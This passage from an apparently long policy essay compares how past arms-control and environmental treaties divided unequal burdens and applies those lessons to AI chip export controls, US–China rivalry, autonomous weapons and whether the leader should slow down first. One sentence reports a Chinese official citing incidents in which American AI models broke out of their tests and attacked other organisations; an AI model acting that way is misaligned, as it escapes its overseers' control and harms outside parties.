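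The navies scrapped their ships as the treaty directed, and defence budgets fell. But competition moved to cruisers and submarines, whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit, and both Italy and Japan built cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit for a single ship. A further treaty in 1930 gave Japan almost 70 per cent of American strength in smaller warships overall. For heavy cruisers, the U.S. Naval Institute describes a compromise in which the United States would finish its last ones only in 1938, so Japan would have 72 per cent of American strength in 1935 and a declining share after that. Japanese admirals bitterly opposed the deal, and a gunman shot the prime minister who had pushed it through.

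On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the 1922 treaty. In an accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, its ambassador said that Japan wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system" and proposed a common upper limit for all navies. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, rejected this in January 1936 in a statement he cabled home in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. He argued that equal fleets would not make countries equally secure, because some had longer coasts and more distant possessions to defend. Japan, with fewer such commitments, would be much stronger than the others in its own waters. The Japanese delegation walked out, and the treaty lapsed at the end of the year.

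Davis was right that identical limits can have unequal effects. But the country with the larger navy was deciding how much security Japan needed, and Davis's counter-offer of a proportional cut for everyone would have kept the ratio permanently. He later told the Senate, in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), that Japan had denounced the treaty "because of its rigidity".

The collapse had other causes besides the ratio. Japan had invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and governments had begun to see shipbuilding as a way out of the Depression. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the treaty had only confirmed limits the three governments already wanted. On that view, the treaty ended when the governments no longer wanted those limits. Still, a permanent ratio gave the treaty's Japanese opponents a grievance they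 could raise at every renewal.

### Unequal cuts to zero

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the totals as 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. If each country had destroyed 846 missiles, the Soviet Union would have had 1,000 left and the United States none.

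The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union eighteen months to destroy their missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years to destroy the longer-range ones. After 29 months, each side's deployed longer-range missiles could carry no more than 180 warheads in total. The Soviet Union had more to remove by then, so it had to cut faster. Both sides then went from a similar level to zero.

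Both sides finished on time. The Soviet Union destroyed its last launchers on 28 May 1991, four days before the deadline, according to an official inspection history published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Inspectors watched the destruction. FAS also records that they began by visiting 130 Soviet sites and 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Inspections could continue until 2001.

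The Soviet Union had good reasons to accept the larger cut. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms. The treaty later broke down over a new Russian missile. The United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. Russia denied the charge. American intelligence had found the missile without inspectors, but Washington had no way to reverse the breach. The treaty had ended the inequality between its two members but did not restrict any other country, and American officials also objected that China was free to build the same kind of missile.

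### One ban, with time for holders to comply

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, forbids every party to make, keep or use chemical weapons, but it gave parties that already had them time to destroy them. Those parties had to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten. The other members could extend the final date by up to five years, to April 2012.

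In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed that the United States keep 2 per cent of its chemical weapons until every country able to make them had joined the planned Chemical Weapons Convention. Other governments objected that this would create two classes of member, as in the NPT, and he dropped the idea in May 1991. The United States later ratified the convention about six months before Russia did.

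None of the five holders that joined early destroyed all its weapons by the ten-year deadline. Albania finished a few months late, in July 2007, and South Korea and India finished within extensions. Russia, with about 40,000 tonnes, finished in September 2017. The United States, with about 28,000, finished in July 2023, more than eleven years after the last date the convention allowed. Russia had been short of money, and Americans living near the disposal sites had opposed burning the weapons.

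The other members mostly tolerated the delay. In December 2011 they voted to let the United States and Russia continue destroying their stocks under closer reporting, and only Iran opposed it. By early 2012 the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stock under inspection, and Russia about 60 per cent. Because the schedule set percentages, members could tell exactly how late each country was, which they cannot do under Article VI of the NPT because it has no such schedule.

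States without chemical weapons got rather little for agreeing not to acquire them. The Chemical Weapons Convention promises its members help against chemical attack and cooperation in peaceful chemistry, and it restricts sales of some chemicals to countries that don't join. But few states without chemical weapons wanted them. The weapons were also of limited use to the largest holders, which had nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces.

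*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements and concludes that verification is essential, citing the secret Soviet biological weapons programme as a warning. But inspection works much better on weapons that a state has declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of everything it had declared. Inspection did not prevent its air force from dropping sarin again in 2017. After the attacks, investigators established that Syria was responsible, and the convention's members suspended some of its rights.

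### A delay and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The most important were CFCs, used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Industrialised countries had used most of the CFCs, while developing countries expected to need more as their people bought refrigerators.

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year, about a quarter of the American level at the time. Eligibility depended on consumption, which governments could measure, so a country could lose the extra time if its use grew too much.

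The delay alone did not persuade China and India, the two most important non-members, to join. If both had reached the threshold, they would have used over 500,000 tonnes a year, around half of world use in 1986. They stayed out until the parties agreed in London in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund would start with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

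The deal had several parts that depended on one another:

1. Industrialised countries cut first. After several amendments, they had to stop producing and using CFCs by 1996, with minor exceptions.
2. They paid into the fund. Its committee has seven members from each group, and a decision needs a majority in both.
3. Developing countries froze their CFC use in 1999, halved it by 2005 and ended it by 2010.
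4. A developing country that could not comply because money or technology had not arrived could say so, and the others would then hold off from non-compliance proceedings until they had met to consider its case.
5. Members could not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out.

Every UN member has since joined, and they have cut their use of the chemicals covered by the original bans by about 99 per cent. Donors have paid several billion dollars into the fund over more than thirty years.

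Cheating has happened, but scientists can detect it by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers led by the US government's atmospheric agency reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Another team traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back sharply. Air samples make it easier to locate the region responsible than the factory, and the rise went on for some years before anyone noticed.

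The ozone treaty also had an unusually easy problem. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion up to 2075. It valued the resulting reduction in skin cancer deaths at over a trillion dollars, even if no other country acted. The United States therefore had a strong interest in going first.

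### Developed countries take the lead

The UN climate convention of 1992 was based on a similar principle, that developed countries should take the lead because they had caused most of the problem and were best able to act. But negotiators listed these countries by name in an annex. The annex set no income or emissions level at which other countries would be added, and it never included Singapore or the rich Gulf states.

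In July 1997, while countries were negotiating binding emissions targets, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign an agreement limiting developed countries' emissions unless it also set specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. These terms did not require equal cuts, but they ruled out even a ten-year delay like the one developing countries were given for CFCs.

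In the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, the developed countries agreed to cut their combined emissions by about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The protocol set no limits for developing countries and no date for them to accept any. President Clinton's government signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The countries that stayed in met their first targets, helped by purchased credits and the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc. World emissions kept rising, and China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006.

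Developing countries could fairly reply to the Senate that the United States had emitted far more per person and over a much longer period, and that in 1992 it had agreed to move first. But an agreement that indefinitely leaves out the fastest-growing emitters cannot control total emissions, and it lets opponents in rich countries argue that their countries' sacrifices will achieve nothing.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 largely replaced negotiated duties with pledges that each country chooses for itself. Every country must submit a pledge every five years and report on its progress, but none has a legal duty to achieve its target. The agreement says that developed countries "should" continue to take the lead. An earlier draft said "shall", but American negotiators insisted on the weaker word because a binding target might have needed the Senate's approval. Nearly every country joined, including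 China and India, although the United States has since left twice. The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2 degrees, but in 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees. Letting each state choose its own duty made joining easy, but it left states with no agreed standard for judging whether another had done too little.

### Joining before or after disarming

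Under Article 4 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), a nuclear-armed state can join in two ways. It can destroy its weapons and then join, in which case an international authority verifies the destruction. If it joins while it still has weapons, it must immediately take them off operational status and, within sixty days, submit a plan for destroying them. In 2022 the parties set a ten-year limit for the destruction, with a possible extension of up to five years, much like the Chemical Weapons Convention.

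Both routes end with every state under the same rule, but neither makes one nuclear-armed state's cuts depend on another's. The United States could join, disarm on schedule and still face a fully armed Russia. The treaty allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice, but not during an armed conflict, when a disarmed state might most want to leave. It also leaves the verifying authority to be chosen later. No nuclear-armed state has tried either route.

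### Which designs worked?

The table applies the three questions to each design.

| Treaty | Does the inequality end? | What do states giving up an option get? | Can others see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | No | For Japan, a freeze on Pacific bases | Large ships yes, their exact size no |
| INF, 1987 | Yes, in three years | The other side's missiles go too | Yes, with inspectors until 2001 |
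| Chemical weapons | Yes, but eleven years late | Some aid and trade | Declared stocks yes, hidden ones often not |
| Montreal | Yes, by 2010 for CFCs | Time and money | Mostly, after a delay |
| Kyoto | No date | Some project finance | Yes, from reported emissions |
| Paris | Each state chooses | Promised finance | A missed pledge is visible but not a breach |
| TPNW | Yes, if holders join | Help for victims of testing, not payment for abstaining | Not yet for weapons, since no authority exists |

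The INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol did the most to eliminate the weapons or chemicals they targeted. Each set the same final rule for every member, with dates for reaching it. The largest holders took part and made the largest cuts, and other members could measure their progress. Only the Montreal Protocol provided substantial payments to non-holders. These were probably necessary because China and India were giving up chemicals they wanted, whereas most countries had no plans for chemical weapons.

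These features may not explain the results. In each case the main holders had already found they could manage without what they gave up. Companies could replace CFCs cheaply, generals had better weapons than nerve gas, and the Soviet Union gained from the removal of American missiles. No comparably cheap substitute for coal and oil existed in 1997. Governments may agree to an end date mainly when they expect to be ready by then, so a firm date could be as much a sign of an easy problem as a cause of success.

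The Montreal Protocol offers some evidence that treaty design also matters. The chemicals and the ten-year delay were the same before and after 1990, but China and India joined only once there was a fund. But by then the trade restrictions were also about to take effect, and CFC makers were already planning to stop production.

The Protocol's 2016 Kigali amendment allows a comparison with the Senate's climate vote. It required countries to reduce HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. Developed countries had to begin cutting in 2019. China and most other developing countries did not have to freeze their use until 2024, and India and some hot countries until 2028. Although this was a climate agreement with an unequal timetable, the US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. American companies already made the substitutes and wanted to sell them abroad. The unequal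 treatment still bothered senators, who also voted 96 to 0 for a declaration that China should no longer count as a developing country.

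## Which states say that limits on AI are unequal, and what is their case?

The treaties on warships, missiles and CFCs divided burdens among states that had agreed to them. Most limits on artificial intelligence so far have come from one government, the United States. Since 2022 it has decided which countries may buy the best chips for training frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In June 2026 it also briefly decided who could use two finished models. China objects to the chip restrictions and to any slowdown that would leave it behind. States without a frontier developer mostly ask for computing power, affordable models and a part in writing the rules.

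### China's fear of a permanent second place

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, CEO of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

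Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that China's government sees calls for a slower pace as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". If both countries stopped on the same day, American companies would keep their stronger models and larger stock of chips, while Chinese companies would lose their chance to catch up. Japan made a similar complaint about the naval ratio of 1922. China's complaint has more force if the chip restrictions continue during the slowdown, because American companies could then keep adding computing power to use when the slowdown ended.

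This suspicion affected the first official talks between the United States and China on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". But six months after the talks, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. China may have been able to accept that limit because it applied equally to both countries and did not preserve either one's lead in AI.

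The China scholar Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, adds that Chinese officials see the danger as more distant. American developers think AI systems may soon improve themselves faster than people can control. Chinese companies are also working on self-improving AI, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they expect that moment to come much later. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and Chan asks why they would accept a slowdown when they do not think a crisis is near. China's rules deal mainly with more immediate worries such as deepfakes of political leaders, psychological dependence on chatbots and social unrest.

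In the earlier model of treaty entry, a follower with a 20 per cent chance of winning the race preferred an agreement at any level of risk. China's reluctance makes sense if its leaders hold different beliefs. Suppose they consider catastrophe very unlikely and give China a 40 per cent chance of winning. Racing is then worth about 0.6 to them on the model's scale, so they would refuse an agreement worth 0.5 that left China permanently behind. They may also doubt that AI offers a single prize. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races, including one to spread AI through manufacturing and the rest of the economy.

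If Chan is right, the chip controls may have made a slowdown harder to negotiate, because they hold Chinese developers back and so make the danger look further off. Chinese views are changing. Chan reports that President Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July 2026, and that a senior cybersecurity official later cited incidents in which American models broke out of their tests and attacked other organisations.

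Some Americans doubt that China's indifference to the race is sincere. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, says China did not choose to fall behind. He points out that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories openly complain that they are short of computing power, and some say they may never catch up. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by claiming to be behind, as it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

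China would gain from the changes it demands, but Remler's evidence supports part of its case. If Chinese developers are as short of chips as he says, the American restrictions are probably holding them back, and a freeze would leave them well behind.

### From three tiers to five named countries

The restrictions themselves have changed several times since 2022, and the United States has applied some of them to countries other than China.

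| When | What the US Commerce Department did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | China |
| January 2025 | Issued a rule sorting all countries into three tiers | Mainly about 120 countries in the middle tier |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China | China, until the department relented that summer |
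| January 2026 | Allowed sales of some stronger chips to China on conditions | China |
| June 2026 | Restricted access to two Anthropic models | All foreign nationals, for eighteen days |
| November 2026 | Required licences for five more countries and for large-scale remote use by Chinese companies | China, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil |

The Biden administration issued the January 2025 rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days. Under the rule, the United States and eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country, including India, Brazil, Singapore and Switzerland, would have faced caps. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, says the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies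 that accepted security conditions.

Governments in the middle tier objected to the rule, as did Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The administration accepted the main complaint about the tiers. According to Kharon, a research company, the Commerce Department's export bureau said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

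President Trump then let China buy somewhat better chips. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) sets out the licence conditions. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the maker had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and the buyer had to screen its users. The cap tied the amount China could buy to American demand.

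Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that will give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule sets the same limit for companies from Russia, Iran and other listed countries, but exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Guo called the rule economic coercion and promised a response, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*.

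The same rule formally abolished the three tiers but requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the department sees a "higher-than-normal" risk that the chips will end up in China. Shipments to American-owned companies are exempt if exporters report them. Amazon can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies said the rule would affect telephone companies, research institutes and "sovereign AI" projects, in which a country tries to own its computing power instead of renting it from foreigners.

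The American worry about diversion has some basis. The same adviser said that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the past two years had passed through Southeast Asia. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's chip revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong replied that most of the other chips go straight to buyers in other countries. That explains the difference, but not where all the chips ended up.

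Singapore and Malaysia have protested much less than China. Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks and said he cared most about keeping chips available to local users. Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply. Both countries have a lot of investment to lose, so their cooperation does not prove that they think the rule is fair. They can also do more than China to ease the restrictions they face, because when the department considers a licence for one of the five countries, it takes account of how well that country enforces its own export controls. No commitment on AI safety would entitle China to unrestricted chips, whereas any country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining and accepting the common rule.

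### The American defence of denial

American officials defend the chip controls as a way to slow a military rival. AI can help with weapons design, cyberattacks and intelligence, and training the best models takes large numbers of chips that rely on American technology. The United States hopes to delay China's military use of AI by refusing to sell it these chips, without trusting Chinese promises or inspecting Chinese laboratories. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of a House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years.

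Japan and the Netherlands, American allies that make much of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, introduced similar export controls in 2023. They cited security and did not name China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that American policy drew both countries into the dispute against their will.

The essay also disputes the military argument, saying that the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces, and that no government would let its military put sensitive data on rented foreign computers. This is a fair point about running military systems on rented chips, but it is weaker on training, because a civilian company could train a general-purpose model abroad and the army could then use it on Chinese computers.

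*A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more convincingly that export controls prevent an international safety regime, which could not work without China. The Geneva talks support this argument, since the Chinese side spent the time on export controls. But "prevent" is too strong, because the United States and China reached their nuclear agreement in the same year as those talks, with the controls in force, and in September 2026 they agreed to further talks on AI.

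China has itself limited exports of rare earths and other minerals that foreign manufacturers need, partly in retaliation for the American controls, so it does not object to export controls in principle. It also has not always wanted the chips it complains about losing. In 2025, after Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip again, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it and favoured domestic chips. China wants to stop depending on a supplier that can cut it off, and the American rules give its own chipmakers a protected market while they improve.

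The two governments also accuse each other of cheating. In April 2026 the White House said that Chinese actors were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, that is, to train cheaper models on the answers of better ones. CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry called such claims groundless and told the United States to stop its "technological coercion". After the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3, in July, the Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had copied American models but said that the practice was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). If the American accusation is true, Chinese developers have recovered part of what the chip controls deny them. That would weaken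 their complaint, but it would also suggest that the controls work less well than their supporters hope.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to particular AI models, apparently for the first time. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, while Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, was open only to selected users. On 12 June the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details, but officials seemed to be worried about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and said other public models could do the same things.

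Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Two weeks later the government let it restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted companies and institutions. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions. By then Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and work with officials on standards for future ones, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The restrictions had come days after the company gave Indian companies early access to Mythos, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*.

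The government can reply that it acted on a security problem and ended the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with it. Still, the order used citizenship to decide who was dangerous. It cut off foreigners, even those in allied countries or on Anthropic's own safety staff, and Americans lost access only as a side effect. Foreign governments had no say in the order or in the terms for lifting it. A hospital or ministry abroad that builds a service on an American model now knows it could lose access in an afternoon.

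Open models reduce this danger. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can take those copies back. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, which Chan considers nearly as powerful as the best American ones. American officials can therefore say that countries without their own developer are hardly shut out of AI. But running a strong model for many users takes a lot of chips, and its developer may not publish the next one. The argument also makes chip controls harder to justify, since they cannot stop the spread of capabilities that anyone can already download.

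### What states without a frontier developer want

Most states are outside the race to build frontier models, as Mexico was outside the atomic race in 1946, so they would give up little under a limit on training. They care more about what they can buy, what it costs and who decides.

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that governing AI also means giving everyone access to it, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skilled people, data and money are scarcest. India hosted the next summit a year later, and the summit's declaration included a voluntary charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI. At a meeting of the BRICS countries in July 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund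 for computing, data and training. The Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries, rejected "technological monopolies" at its Havana summit in 2023.

Rules cause only part of this inequality. Most African countries would have few AI data centres even if the United States lifted every export control, because they lack money and reliable electricity. A fund like the one for ozone would help them more than a change in the law. But poor countries without AI developers have much less to withhold than China and India did over CFCs, so they depend more on arguments about fairness and on the goodwill of richer states.

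India and Brazil have more to lose from limits on AI. Both have many programmers and want their own AI developers. They could reasonably fear that an agreement between today's leaders in AI would fix the list of permitted developers, as the NPT fixed the list of nuclear-weapon states.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies in which every region would be represented. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who review research and report on AI's risks and benefits. The other is a yearly dialogue among governments, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American officials said the panel exceeded the UN's proper role, and a White House adviser told the Indian summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The two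 bodies let smaller states be heard and may give them better information, but neither can order anyone to share chips or stop training a model.

As an alternative, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai in July 2025, and the organisation was established a year later. Speaking in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for a global effort on AI and objected to "overstretching" national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, had made similar points to the UN Security Council in September 2025, when he asked for a non-discriminatory environment for technology and help in closing a "North-South AI divide" (CoinGeek, *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*).

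Critics think China is using these states' grievances to gain influence. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records a Chinese reporter's question about claims that Beijing was courting the Global South to win its contest with Washington, and that its open models were a trap. A country that builds on Chinese models does risk depending on China for updates and advice. But an American offer carries a similar risk, as the June order showed, and a government with two suppliers can bargain with both. China speaks for developing countries on access, but in AI it is much closer to the leader than to them. A deal that lifted chip controls on China alone would meet its main demand but do very little for Kenya.

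### Autonomous weapons

The positions are reversed for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions. States without advanced AI are among those asking for limits on these weapons, and several of the most capable military powers resist such limits.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. More than 120 states want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines, and the UN secretary-general asked for one by the end of 2026. The United States, Russia, India and Israel have opposed new binding rules, mostly arguing that the existing laws of war are enough or that a treaty would be premature. In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to draw up the elements of an agreement in time for a review conference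 in 2026, but did not decide whether the agreement should be binding.

In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for more talks on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later, the United States also voted against a resolution on these weapons. Senator Ted Cruz put the American worry bluntly in September 2026, when he said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

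China says it wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Its defence ministry repeated in March 2026 that people must control all such weapons, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). But China has proposed to ban only weapons that combine several extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started and being able to learn to exceed what their makers intended. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little under the ban.

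The states that want a treaty can fairly accuse the United States of inconsistency, since it limits other states' access to chips because of what their armies might do with AI but refuses a binding limit on what its own army does with it. The best American reply is that a ban would be hard to inspect. A drone that a soldier steers by radio can look the same as one that chooses its own targets, and a software update may turn the first into the second. An equal ban could therefore leave the states that obeyed it weaker than those that cheated. That is a good reason to start with rules that outsiders can check, perhaps on where and for how long such weapons may operate, but it does not justify refusing to negotiate any binding rule.

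## Should the country that is ahead in AI slow down first?

China's government says that a slowdown would lock in America's lead in AI, while many Americans say it would make America lose that lead. Both claims depend on how large the lead is and how quickly China could close it.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Since 2023 the best Chinese models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one score. The gap has varied between four and 14 months, and American companies built every model that held the top score in that period. Finke (2026) bases his assumption of a seven-month gap on Epoch's figure in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July workshop.

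Estimates from late 2026 are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap between American and Chinese AI at six and a half months. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put it at six or seven months but suggested adding about two more. This is because American companies often keep their best models private for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly.

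Other measures give different results. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. On one set of tests, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 on another index and the best Chinese model 47, and that China's lag might grow to nine months.

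These figures can all be right. Scores bunch together when the best models get most of a test right, and a harder test spreads them out. Turning scores into months also takes some judgement, because companies release models at irregular intervals. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the follower with the nearest better model, the nearest worse one or a smooth trend line, and each choice gives a different answer. Seven months is the best single figure, but the true gap could easily be a few months more or less.

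### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The US government owned the bombs it offered to give up in 1946, but private companies own the leading AI models, so a president who wanted to slow AI development would need their consent or a new law. The companies can't easily agree to slow down together, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

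AI is also much easier to copy than a bomb. A thief who obtained a model's weights would have the whole model. Even without the weights, a developer can train a model on another model's answers, so a leader in AI helps its followers just by selling its product.

The AI frontier also keeps moving. A bomb of 1945 design can still destroy a city, but a leading AI model soon becomes ordinary. A treaty that listed the states with frontier AI on a certain date, as the NPT did with nuclear weapons, would soon be obsolete. If the average gap holds, China will have models as good as today's American ones in about seven months, whatever the United States does next.

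A leader that pauses AI development gives up future capability but keeps all its models and chips, and it can start again the next day. Pausing first is therefore less dangerous than it would have been for the United States to dismantle its bombs first in 1946. It also reassures a follower less, because the leader still has all its advantages.

### How long would the lead last?

Suppose both countries now progress at the same speed. The leader is G months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its old pace, while the follower carries on as before. The gap shrinks by 1 − f months every month, so the lead lasts

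G / (1 − f) months.

If the leading country slowed to half pace while its rival kept going at full pace, a seven-month lead would last 14 months, compared with seven months in a full pause. If the real lead were only four months, the shortest that Epoch found, it would last eight months at half pace.

A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer but doesn't give the leader more time for safety work, because the longest delay it can gain before the follower catches up equals its original lead. With a seven-month lead, it could pause for seven months or work at half pace for 14. Either way, it would end up seven months behind its original schedule. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. On these assumptions, the United States cannot get that much time by slowing down on its own unless it lets China catch up.

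The formula assumes a steady pace of progress, which may be wrong. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. If progress speeds up once models pass a certain level, a follower that reached that level while the leader held back could close the remaining gap much faster than the formula implies.

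However, a cut in computing power slows a country less than one might expect. ChinaTalk uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months if all are worth the same. American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead, and would lose no more as long as the new ratio held. Those that gave up three quarters would lose six and a half months, which is nearly all of their actual lead. The essay similarly concludes that such restrictions would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

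### If China depends on copying

Chinese companies are about seven months behind in AI, although the difference in computing power should put them 13 months behind. The Institute for Progress attributes the six-and-a-half-month difference to distillation. According to 80,000 Hours, distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would.

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, in which a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. The term covers more than distillation. A company a few months behind can also buy the same training data more cheaply, adopt methods that others have already tested and hear about new techniques from researchers. If Chinese progress depends on drafting, an American slowdown would slow China too.

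How much it would slow China depends on whether the benefit of copying lasts. If Chinese companies keep everything they have learned and can continue at full speed from where they are, they have seven months to make up. At the other extreme, if copying can only bring them level with the best American model and their own research is 13 months behind, they could draw close quite soon but would not overtake until that research had closed the gap. The table shows how long the United States would stay ahead in each case.

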